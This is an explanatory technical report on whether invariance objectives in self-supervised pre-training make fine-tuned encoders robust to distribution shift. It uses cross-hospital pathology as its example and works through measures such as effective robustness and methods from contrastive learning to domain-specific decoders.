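# Do invariance objectives in pre-training make fine-tuned models more robust to distribution shift?

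## The question and the terms it needs

In pre-training, the first stage in building many machine-learning systems, a neural network learns general features from a large collection of data, usually without labels. Developers then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller labelled set. Some pre-training methods include an invariance objective, a loss term or training design that rewards the network for representing an input the same way whatever camera, hospital, laboratory or language it came from. Researchers add such objectives hoping that the adapted network will stay accurate on data from new sources. Whether it does depends partly on the objective and partly on what developers do with the network after pre-training.

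### A tumour detector at a second hospital

This report uses pathology as its running example. Laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and scan them into very large images, and each laboratory does this slightly differently. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input, here a small patch of a slide, into a vector of features called its representation. Developers pre-train pathology encoders on slides from many hospitals. For example, Prov-GigaPath was pre-trained on 171,189 slides from 28 cancer centres, according to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*.

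Variety in the pre-training data does not by itself teach an encoder to ignore which hospital an image came from. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that the usual methods of learning without labels aim to capture any difference in the data, including differences in staining and scanning. An invariance objective is meant to stop the encoder from capturing these staining and scanning differences.

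Suppose hospital A wants a tumour detector and has several thousand patches that its pathologists have labelled as tumour or normal. Detecting tumours is the downstream task. The way to adapt the encoder that takes the least computation is a linear probe. The developers freeze the encoder $g$, which preserves any invariance it has, and train only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot g(x) + b$ and predicts "tumour" when the sum is positive. In full fine-tuning, the developers also update the encoder's weights, which changes the representation and can remove its invariance.

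The hospital then sends the detector to hospital B. Each hospital is a domain, meaning a source or condition of data, and a distribution shift is a difference between the adaptation data and the test data. Accuracy on new slides from hospital A is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on slides from hospital B is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Both terms are defined relative to the adaptation data, not the pre-training data, which may well include unlabelled slides from hospital B. Some experiments include them on purpose.

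The drop from ID to OOD accuracy can be large. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark version of this task from 455,954 lymph-node patches from five hospitals. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) used this benchmark to train networks on labelled patches from three hospitals and test them on patches from another. They used empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average loss on the labelled data with no invariance term. ID accuracy averaged 90.6% and OOD accuracy 82.0%. OOD accuracy also varied much more across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points, against 1.2 for ID accuracy.

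### Kinds of shift

A new hospital is only one way for test data to differ from adaptation data. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains,

$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of inputs and labels in domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. If the test data come from a domain whose share in the adaptation data was zero, the model faces a new domain. Their wildlife task is of this kind. A model learns to name 182 species in photographs from one set of motion-triggered cameras and then has to do so for cameras elsewhere, with different light, angles and vegetation.

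If the domains stay the same and only their shares change, the shift is a change in the mix of subgroups. In the same benchmark's satellite task, where the test images also come from later years than the training images, a model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. The same model's overall accuracy would be about 53% with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 44% with equal numbers.

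A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the adaptation data but fails under shift. BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute at the Technical University of Berlin, gives an example from the study by Kömen and colleagues. A model had learned to associate one hospital's slides with healthy tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. The association failed on this patch even though the hospital was not new.

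These cases overlap, since spurious correlations often break because the mix changes. An invariance objective can help more in some cases than in others. In BIFOLD's example, an encoder that discards the hospital's signature removes the shortcut. At a new hospital, such an encoder helps if the new stain differs from the old ones in roughly the way the old ones differed from each other. There is less reason to expect much help when the model does badly on a subgroup because it has seen few examples of it.

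### What invariance is and how to measure it

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, use the standard definition. An encoder $g$ is invariant to a transformation $t$ if

$$g(t(x)) = g(x)$$

for every input $x$. When $t$ is a rotation or a change of hue, a few lines of code produce $t(x)$ and anyone can check the equation. A change of domain is harder, because no program turns a patch from hospital A into exactly the patch that hospital B would have made from the same tissue. Occasionally someone collects the pairs physically. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, had the same stained sections from a large cancer trial imaged on five different scanners, which gives true matched pairs for the scanner, though not for the staining.

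Without pairs, researchers compare whole populations instead. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls a representation $Z$ domain-invariant if its distribution is the same in both domains, $p_s(Z) = p_t(Z)$. This property differs from the equation above and is worse in one respect, because an encoder that separates tumour from normal tissue perfectly cannot satisfy it if 10% of hospital A's patches contain tumour and 40% of hospital B's do. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) notes that the distributions can also match when one hospital's tumour patches get the same representations as the other's normal patches. Its remedy is to compare the domains within each class as well.

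Exact equality almost never holds in a trained network, so the useful quantity is a degree of invariance. The raw distance between $g(t(x))$ and $g(x)$ will not do, since multiplying every feature by ten multiplies that distance by ten and changes nothing of substance. Speicher and colleagues divide it by a typical distance:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average distance between two transformed versions of one input}}{\text{average distance between two random inputs}}.$$

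If two scans of one piece of tissue lie 2 units apart in the representation and two random patches lie 10 apart, the sensitivity is 0.2. A lower value means more invariance. An encoder that maps every patch to the same vector satisfies $g(t(x)) = g(x)$ perfectly but is useless. The division exposes this degenerate solution because the ratio becomes zero over zero. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) normalises differently, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the features vary in each direction, and the cosine similarity, which compares the angles of the vectors and ignores their lengths.

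Invariance can also be measured without pairs, by training a classifier to predict the domain from the representation. The further its accuracy is above chance, the less invariant the representation is. By this test, current pathology encoders are far from invariant. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten encoders on patches from five medical centres. A logistic regression on the features of one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the correct centre 99.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on slides from one group of patients to identify the scanner, then tested it on slides from another group. Its accuracy was between 0.986 and 1.000 for all eight encoders.

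The two kinds of measure can disagree. If a scanner adds a tiny constant to one feature out of a thousand, and that feature otherwise hardly varies, the normalised distance between scans is close to zero, yet a classifier can identify the scanner every time. This matters only if the tumour classifier uses that feature. For this reason, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* draws the domain classifier from the same family of functions as the label classifier, which leaves out domain information that the label classifier could not decode. Kömen and colleagues use the robustness index, which reflects whether neighbouring patches in the representation tend to share tissue type or hospital.

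### Accuracy under shift, and effective robustness

OOD accuracy is what the user at hospital B cares about. It has a drawback as a measure of robustness, because models that are better in general tend to be better everywhere, and a method might raise OOD accuracy simply by raising ID accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the OOD accuracy of a model above what its ID accuracy predicts from the trend across other models. In the notation of Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

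$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the trend. They fit it as a straight line after converting each accuracy $\alpha$ to its log-odds, $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, because the points lie closest to a line on that scale.

Suppose that across many ordinary models, the odds of a correct answer at hospital B are a third of the odds at hospital A. A model with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 at hospital A, so the trend predicts odds of 3 to 1 at hospital B, or 75% accuracy. If it reaches 78%, its effective robustness is +3 points. A model with 95% ID accuracy has odds of 19 to 1 at hospital A, so the trend predicts about 86.4% accuracy at hospital B. If it reaches 86%, its effective robustness is −0.4 points, but it still makes far fewer mistakes at hospital B than the first model (14% compared with 22%).

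So a method can have a positive $\rho$ and still not be worth using. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which introduced the measure, pairs it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, and requires a useful intervention to improve both. If adding an invariance term turned the example's 95% model into the 90% one, effective robustness would rise by more than three points, but accuracy at hospital B would fall by eight.

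The measure also requires a trend to exist. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) finds straight-line trends for many natural shifts but also gives examples of shifts without one, where $\beta$ has no clear meaning. When two models are trained on different image collections, it is also not obvious which collection's test set should count as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines this problem.

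### Three questions that come apart

The claim that an invariance objective makes models robust combines three questions: whether the pre-trained representation is invariant, whether the invariance survives adaptation, and whether OOD accuracy rises. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The figures below are invented and describe two encoders pre-trained on slides from ten hospitals, one with an invariance term and one without. Each is adapted to hospital A in both of the ways described above. The hospital column gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts which of the ten hospitals a patch came from, using the adapted representation; guessing would give 10%.

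| Encoder | Adaptation | Hospital predicted | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term | Linear probe | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| With the term | Linear probe | 14% | 88% | 79% |
| Without the term | Full fine-tuning | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| With the term | Full fine-tuning | 91% | 96% | 83% |

The linear probe keeps the encoder frozen, so the invariance is preserved and the hospital is nearly unrecoverable from the encoder's features. OOD accuracy still falls by one point. The invariance term may have removed colour information that identified the hospital but also helped distinguish tumour from normal tissue. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 9, but only because ID accuracy falls by more than OOD accuracy. Under full fine-tuning, training on labels from hospital A restores most of the information that pre-training had suppressed, and the two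 encoders perform equally well.

Published results show a similar pattern. Henriksen and colleagues trained the downstream network on frozen features, with added loss terms that reward agreement between scans of the same tissue. As they raised the weight on these terms, predictions at first became both more consistent and more accurate. Beyond a certain weight, consistency kept improving but accuracy fell, and the best weight differed widely between encoders and between tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjusts encoders after pre-training. The robustness index rises for every encoder, while class separation among neighbouring patches changes comparatively little. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) first verifies that two representations lead to exactly the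 same predictions and then measures how far they differ in invariance, so accuracy could not reveal any difference it finds.

### The comparison that would isolate the objective

To isolate the effect of the invariance term, an experimenter would pre-train two encoders that differ only in the term's weight, which is set to zero for one of them. Both would use the same slides, architecture, augmentations and compute in pre-training, then the same labels from hospital A, the same adaptation method and the same tuning effort. The experimenter would measure invariance before and after adaptation, then ID and OOD accuracy, and would choose settings using data from a validation hospital rather than hospital B.

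Each of these controls prevents a real error. In the lymph-node task of Sagawa and colleagues, augmenting the labelled images, including randomly changing their colour, raised OOD accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% with no other change to ordinary training. If only the encoder with the invariance term received such augmentation, researchers could mistake an 11-point gain from augmentation for an effect of the term. The number of runs also matters. With a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs, ten runs on each side give a standard error of about 3.3 points on the difference, so a true gain of three points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

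Published work falls short of this design in different ways. A theorem can establish what follows from invariance under stated assumptions, but not whether hospital B satisfies them. Experiments on synthetic images come closest to full control. Speicher and colleagues paste photographs of objects onto backgrounds and train pairs of models whose training images differ only in the transformations applied, so that one model in each pair learns the invariances the target task needs and the other does not. They keep the encoder frozen because retraining it would alter the invariance they want to study. Their experiments therefore leave open whether invariance survives full fine-tuning, and rotating a pasted object is a much simpler change than switching laboratories.

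Benchmark trials use realistic shifts and measure the OOD accuracy that matters in practice, but they usually test a pre-training objective together with other changes. Sagawa and colleagues gave every method the same labelled data, but only the methods compared with the ERM baseline also used unlabelled data. If a pre-training method beats ERM there, the gain may come from its objective or from the extra data. Studies that follow a model through fine-tuning, as Andreassen and colleagues do epoch by epoch, can show when robustness disappears, but not whether an invariance term would have preserved it.

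Kömen and colleagues surveyed 20 released encoders, the models people actually use, and found that a low robustness index went along with poorer generalisation. But those encoders differ in data, size and objective all at once, so the correlation doesn't show which of these to change. De Jong and colleagues got somewhat nearer to a mechanism by looking at individual errors. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and, where the answer was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, a fifth of them would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, which is good evidence that encoding the centre harms classification, at least by nearest neighbours. But a pre-training term that hides the centre would not necessarily repair the errors. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* distinguishes the part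 of the gap between centres that a better encoder closes unaided from the part that needs an explicit invariance objective, and it includes a control encoder that has the same architecture but was pre-trained on everyday photographs.

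## How pre-training can be made to favour invariance

An invariance objective is never used alone, because an encoder that gives every image the same output would satisfy it perfectly. This failure is called collapse. One part of the pre-training loss therefore rewards the encoder for ignoring a difference, such as the difference in stain between hospitals, and another part rewards it for keeping patches distinguishable. Developers mainly have to choose how to specify the difference. They can imitate it by editing images, label each image with its domain, or record the same object under both conditions.

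### Contrastive learning and the choice of augmentations

Contrastive learning relies on edited images. Software applies random edits, called augmentations, to make two views of each patch in a batch, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. The encoder then has to pick out the second view of a patch from among views of other patches, which are called negatives. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, write the usual loss for patch $i$, known as InfoNCE, as

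$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(z_i, z_j')/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the representations of the two views, $s$ is their cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the correct match and all the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives that most resemble the patch.

The fraction is the probability of the correct match, calculated from the encoder's similarities. If the software changes the colours of each view at random, colour doesn't help to find the match, and the encoder does better by ignoring it. If the software only crops, colour is one of the easiest clues. The augmentations therefore largely determine which invariances the encoder learns. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) adopted a common recipe, which crops the image to between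 8% and 100% of its area, then randomly flips the crop, alters its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, turns it grey, blurs it and inverts its bright pixels.

This approach needs no domain labels, but someone has to know in advance which differences are irrelevant. Lewis and colleagues tested their method on handwritten 3s and 5s, with a different typical colour in each domain. They omitted two edits from the standard recipe: random colour changes, which alone would have removed the domain difference, and flips, because a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3. They point out that with a new hospital, it is unclear which edits would reproduce the shift. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues make the same point about drawings in *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2021), where they note that hardly any edit turns a sketch of a dog into a photograph.

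Augmentations can also make an encoder discard useful features. Random colour changes could make a pathology encoder ignore how darkly a nucleus has stained, which may matter for the diagnosis. Cropping can do the same. *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica et al., 2022) used only two small crops per image, because different small crops leave out different features and an encoder trained to represent many of them alike may drop features that only some contain.

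### Recent methods without negatives

Several newer methods keep the agreement between views but prevent collapse without negatives. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters. For each image, the software takes two large crops and eight small ones. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on other crops, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The loss in the main phase of training is

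$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Koleo}}.$$

The DINO term rewards agreement between the student and teacher about the image as a whole. The iBOT term trains the student to predict the teacher's features for masked patches of the image, and the KoLeo term spreads out the representations in a batch.

Long training with this loss had a side effect. Accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps accuracy at outlining objects began to fall. The features of each small square were growing more like the summary of the whole image, so they carried less information about their own location. A pathologist who wanted to trace a tumour's edge would notice the loss. The developers repaired it with a further term,

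$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

where the rows of $X_S$ are the student's features for the squares of one image and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier version of the teacher. The term keeps the similarities between squares as they were and lets the features themselves move. It is not an invariance objective, since, as *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) observes, matching the squares within one view does not explicitly constrain agreement across views.

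LeJEPA is simpler and needs no teacher. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, take $V$ views of an image with representations $z_1, \dots, z_V$, average the representations of the large crops to get $\mu$, and minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert \mu - z_v \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}.$$

The first term pulls the views together. The second, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far the projected values depart from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder makes the first term zero, but its projections form a spike, which SIGReg penalises heavily. Balestriero and LeCun recommend $\lambda = 0.05$. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue that the two terms conflict and that the trained representations do not reach the bell-shaped target.

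None of these losses uses the domain. If every crop of a patch keeps its hospital's colour, then colour is easy to predict from one view to another, and encoding it also helps spread the representations out. Under LeJEPA, for example, hospital A's patches could fill the left half of the bell curve along some direction and hospital B's the right half, without increasing either term of the loss. Dropping the negatives is therefore not enough to prevent a model from lowering its loss by encoding the hospital.

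### ReLIC's penalty on predictions

InfoNCE rewards invariance indirectly, because the encoder benefits from invariance only insofar as it helps to find the match. Mitrovic and colleagues added an explicit penalty in a method called ReLIC. It treats each image as its own class, so the proxy task, the artificial task that stands in for labels in pre-training, is to identify the individual image. Let $p_a(j \mid x_i)$ be the probability that the encoder assigns to image $j$ when it sees image $x_i$ under augmentations $a$. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

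$$-\sum_i \sum_a \log p_a(i \mid x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \sum_{a,a'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_a(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\Vert\,p_{a'}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j p(j)\log\big(p(j)/q(j)\big)$, measures how far the probability distribution $p$ is from the distribution $q$. The penalty has weight $\alpha$.

ReLIC's penalty also applies to changes in the encoder's predictions that leave the contrastive term the same. Suppose the candidates are the correct patch, a tumour patch from hospital B and a normal patch from hospital A. Under one colouring the encoder assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and under another 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The contrastive term is 0.36 both times, because it depends only on the probability of the correct patch. The KL divergence, which ReLIC penalises, is about 0.07, because the colour change altered which wrong patch looked more similar.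 The penalty does not require $g(t(x)) = g(x)$, since two different representations can produce the same predictions.

Mitrovic and colleagues justify the penalty with a causal model. They assume that two hidden variables generate each image, its content $C$ and its style $S$. Content influences the downstream label $Y_t$, style does not, and the two are independent. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, content is the animal's body and style might include the background, the lighting and the camera lens. Changing the style then leaves the relation between content and label as it was:

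$$p^{do(S=s)}(Y_t \mid C) = p^{do(S=s')}(Y_t \mid C) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

Here $do(S=s)$ means setting the style to $s$ without changing the content. Nobody can do this directly to a photograph, so ReLIC uses augmentations as a substitute.

Pre-training does not involve the downstream labels, so a further argument has to connect the proxy task to them. Mitrovic and colleagues call one task a refinement of another if each of its classes lies entirely inside one class of the other. Sorting animals by breed refines sorting them into cats and dogs, and identifying individual images is the finest refinement possible. Their theorem states that if predictions on a refinement $Y^R$ do not change with style, predictions on the coarser task do not change either. The proof splits the coarse prediction into two factors:

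$$p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid g(X)) = \sum_r p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid Y^R = r)\; p^{do(s)}(Y^R = r \mid g(X)).$$

The theorem assumes that the right-hand factor is the same for every style. If the coarse label doesn't depend on style once the fine label is known, the left-hand factor is also the same for every style, and so is the sum. For example, suppose an encoder gives two tumour patches probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and two normal patches 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the stain. The probability of tumour is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 under every stain.

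The assumption about the left-hand factor fails when an augmentation changes the label. A mirrored 3 still counts as the same image in the proxy task, but it is no longer a valid example of a 3. In pathology, recolouring a patch is harmless if the task is to find glands but harmful if it is to judge how strongly cells have taken up a dye. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the choice of augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style. Tomasev and colleagues extended that definition in a successor method by sometimes removing a photograph's background. This helps if the background is only spuriously correlated with the label, but would hurt if the task depends on the surroundings.

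The theorem also requires invariance to every style, but training enforces it only for the edits used, and Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of edits cannot produce all styles. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy either, because a collapsed encoder also meets its condition. Only the contrastive term rules out such an encoder.

ReLIC's penalty may also help by making each class more compact. If crops of two stingray photographs nearly coincide, pulling each photograph towards its own crops also pulls the two photographs towards each other. According to Mitrovic and colleagues, this effect depends on how much the augmented versions of different images overlap, which is a property of the augmentations that developers cannot set directly.

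### Domain-adversarial training and matched statistics

If the difference between hospitals is too complicated to imitate, developers can use domain labels and penalise any trace of the hospital in the representation. Domain-adversarial training adds a classifier that tries to predict the hospital from $g(x)$. The classifier minimises its prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$, while the encoder minimises

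$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} - \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is an ordinary pre-training loss such as InfoNCE and $\eta$ is the weight of the domain term.

A gradient-reversal layer lets both networks train in one step. It sits between the encoder and the classifier and passes the features forward unchanged. The training algorithm then works backwards from the classifier's loss to compute how each feature should change to reduce it, and the layer multiplies that signal by $-\eta$ before it reaches the encoder. Suppose raising a feature that tracks purple stain would reduce the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.4 per unit. With $\eta = 0.5$, the encoder receives a signal of strength 0.2 to lower the feature. As training continues, the classifier learns to identify the hospital from the features, while the encoder learns to remove the information the classifier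 uses. This guarantees little about other classifiers, because if the one used in training is weak or badly trained, it may miss information that a better one would detect.

Matching feature statistics avoids the second network. The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the average representations of the two hospitals, $\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$. Suppose one feature takes the values 4 and 6 at hospital A and 0 and 10 at hospital B. Both averages are 5, so the penalty is zero, although the feature varies much more at hospital B. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, catches this difference by comparing the matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$, which hold the variances and covariances of the $d$ features:

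$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_A - C_B \rVert_F^2.$$

Maximum mean discrepancy applies a set of nonlinear functions to the features and compares the averages of the results, so it can also detect differences in the shape of the distributions.

All these penalties need a domain label for every image but no class labels. They compare whole populations, so if hospital A treats more advanced cancers than the other hospitals, the penalty will push the encoder to weaken the features that indicate advanced cancer along with those that reflect the stain.

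### Choosing negatives by domain

Pre-training can also use domain labels to change the contrastive task itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the negatives come from different domains, ordinary contrastive learning encourages an encoder to record the domain. The following example shows why, using a small batch with invented numbers.

The query is a patch from hospital A. The software only crops, so both views keep the hospital's colour. Two crops of the same patch contain slightly different cells, so let their tissue similarity be 0.8. Let the tissue similarity between the query and any other patch be 0.5. Colour similarity is 1 within a hospital and 0 between hospitals. One encoder represents only tissue. A second represents tissue and colour equally, so its similarity is the average of the two. With $\tau = 0.5$, the terms in the loss are as follows.

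| Compared with the query | Tissue only: $s$ | Tissue only: $e^{s/\tau}$ | Tissue and colour: $s$ | Tissue and colour: $e^{s/\tau}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query's second view | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.90 | 6.05 |
| Another patch from hospital A | 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.75 | 4.48 |
| A patch from another hospital | 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 1.65 |

Suppose first that the batch supplies one negative from hospital A and three from other hospitals. The tissue-only encoder gives the correct match a probability of

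$$\frac{4.95}{4.95 + 4 \times 2.72} = 0.31,$$

for a loss of 1.16. The encoder that also records colour gives it

$$\frac{6.05}{6.05 + 4.48 + 3 \times 1.65} = 0.39,$$

for a loss of 0.94. Colour made one negative harder to reject and three much easier, so training favours the encoder that records the hospital.

If all four negatives instead come from hospital A, the tissue-only encoder's loss is still 1.16, but the other encoder's probability falls to $6.05/(6.05 + 4 \times 4.48) = 0.25$ and its loss rises to 1.38. Colour now adds the same 0.5 to every similarity, which multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, so the factor cancels. Encoding colour therefore only raises the loss, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation and any share given to colour comes out of the share for tissue.

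Because of this cancellation, recording the hospital no longer lowers the loss, but the loss does not directly penalise it either. If colour also varies from slide to slide within hospital A, it helps to separate that hospital's patches, so keeping colour information lowers the loss again. Useful features can cancel too. If hospital A specialises in one subtype of cancer, any feature that all its patches share cannot help tell them apart, even if it would help doctors elsewhere.

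Zhang and colleagues built a method called DARLING on this idea. It sorts stored negatives into a set $Q_d$ for each domain and computes a separate contrastive probability with each set. Writing $s_i$ for the similarity between the two views of image $i$, and $s_{ik}$ for its similarity to negative $k$, the loss for the image is

$$-\log \sum_d w_{id}\, \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{k \in Q_d}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

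The weight $w_{id}$ is a small side network's estimate of the probability that image $i$ comes from domain $d$. If the network assigns all the probability to the image's own domain, only negatives from that domain count. DARLING also adjusts the stored negatives to raise the loss, so that they remain hard to reject as the encoder improves. This step uses only negatives from the image's own domain.

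The weights determine whether recording colour lowers the loss. Suppose the same example has four stored negatives from hospital A and four from hospital B. The encoder that records colour gives the correct match a probability of 0.25 against hospital A's negatives and 0.48 against hospital B's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its loss is 1.29, higher than the tissue-only encoder's 1.16. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its loss falls to 1.07, so training favours recording colour again. DARLING therefore protects most when the side network can easily tell the domains apart, which is also when the encoder has the most to gain from using the domain as a clue.

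Lewis and colleagues keep negatives from every domain and change the temperature for each pair. At the start of each epoch, they train a classifier to predict the domain from the current representation. They use it to compute $w_{ij}$, the probability that patches $i$ and $j$ come from the same domain, and set

$$\tau_{ij} = \max\!\left(\tau_\alpha + \tau_\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{N_D} - w_{ij}\right),\ \tau_{\min}\right),$$

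where $N_D$ is the number of domains, $\tau_\alpha$ is the ordinary temperature, $\tau_\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\tau_{\min}$ stops the temperature from becoming too small. Unlike in domain-adversarial training, the classifier's error never reaches the encoder, so the two do not compete over the encoder's weights.

A lower temperature makes the loss push a similar negative away from the query more strongly. This push is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij}/\tau_{ij})/\tau_{ij}$. With two hospitals and $\tau_\alpha = \tau_\beta = 0.5$, a negative that has a 90% chance of coming from the query's hospital gets a temperature of 0.3, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.7. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the query, the push on the first is about six times as strong as the push on the second. If both have a similarity of −0.5, the push on the first is slightly weaker, so the method acts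 mainly on patches that the encoder still embeds close together.

As the domain becomes harder to predict, every $w_{ij}$ approaches $1/N_D$ and the loss returns to ordinary InfoNCE. Lewis and colleagues consider this an advantage because the encoder can then learn from all the negatives. The formula also implies that the protection against domain features weakens as the encoder drops them. The ordinary loss can then reward those features again until the classifier detects them.

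### Masked autoencoders with a decoder for each domain

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in missing parts of an image. Its encoder turns the visible parts into a representation, and a second network, the decoder, uses that representation to reconstruct the rest. *Domain Invariant Masked Autoencoders for Self-supervised Learning from Multi-domains* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapts this to several domains in a method called DiMAE.

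DiMAE first disguises the image's style. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Yang and colleagues treat amplitude as style and phase as content. For an image $x$ and a randomly chosen image $x'$ from another domain, they compute the amplitude

$$A_{\text{mix}} = \gamma A(x') + (1-\gamma)A(x),$$

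combine it with the original phase of $x$, and convert the result back into an image. They do this with several other domains and blend the results. Methods that also mixed the contents of the images lowered performance by about 10 percentage points in their tests.

DiMAE then hides part of the disguised image and encodes what is left. A decoder that belongs to the image's own domain reconstructs the hidden parts as they looked before the disguise. For an image from domain $j$, the loss is

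$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat{x}^{\,j}_m - x_m)^2,$$

where $x_m$ contains the original pixels of the hidden parts and $\hat{x}^{\,j}_m$ is the reconstruction from decoder $j$.

The separate decoders are essential. A single decoder would have to reconstruct each hospital's patches in that hospital's colours, and it could get the information about which colours to use only from the representation. Training would therefore encourage the encoder to include information about the hospital. With one decoder per hospital, each decoder's weights can store that hospital's typical colours, so the encoder doesn't need to supply them. This only works for features that a hospital's patches have in common. If the stain varies between slides from the same hospital, the decoder still needs information about the individual slide.

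DiMAE needs domain labels because each image has to go to the right decoder. It also relies on Fourier amplitude carrying only style, which is doubtful in pathology. The amplitude at the lowest frequency is the average brightness of a colour channel, so DiMAE partly scrambles how darkly a patch is stained before the encoder sees it. If that darkness reflects the disease, the encoder loses some information about the disease.

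### Matched pairs

A recording of the same object under both conditions makes it unnecessary to guess what counts as style. For tissue that has gone through two scanners, developers can treat the two scans as the two views of one image. Balestriero and LeCun allow for this when they include changes of viewpoint and of sensor among the possible views. With two scans that both count as large views, the first term of LeJEPA's loss becomes

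$$\frac{1-\lambda}{4}\,\lVert g(x_A) - g(x_B) \rVert^2,$$

which penalises exactly the difference between the scans. SIGReg or a set of negatives still has to prevent collapse.

Matched pairs also change the contrastive example. Suppose the correct match is the query's tissue as recorded at another hospital, and the negatives are still one from hospital A and three from elsewhere. The tissue-only encoder still has a loss of 1.16. For the encoder that records colour, the similarity of the correct match falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the loss rises to 1.66. Colour now matches the query to the wrong patch, so using it raises the encoder's loss even when the negatives come from mixed domains.

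True pairs are expensive and capture only the differences between the two recordings. Henriksen and colleagues' pairs, for example, differ in scanner but not in stain. Alignment can also erase detail that only one recording contains. If one scanner resolves the fine texture of a nucleus and the other blurs it, the model can most easily make the two representations agree by ignoring the texture.

Some methods form approximate pairs by matching each image with its nearest neighbour in another domain. Yang and colleagues consider these pairs much noisier than neighbours within one domain, because images with the same meaning can look very different across domains. A wrong pair does more harm than a missing one, because it can train the encoder to ignore differences that matter. For example, pairing a tumour patch from hospital A with a normal patch from hospital B trains the encoder to ignore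 the difference between tumour and normal tissue.

### Losses that act on a discarded layer

Many of these methods add a small network, called a projector or head, on top of the encoder during pre-training. They compute the loss on this network's output rather than directly on the encoder's representation. After pre-training, developers discard the extra network and use the encoder's representation. ReLIC has such a network, and DINOv3 has separate ones for its image-level and iBOT loss terms.

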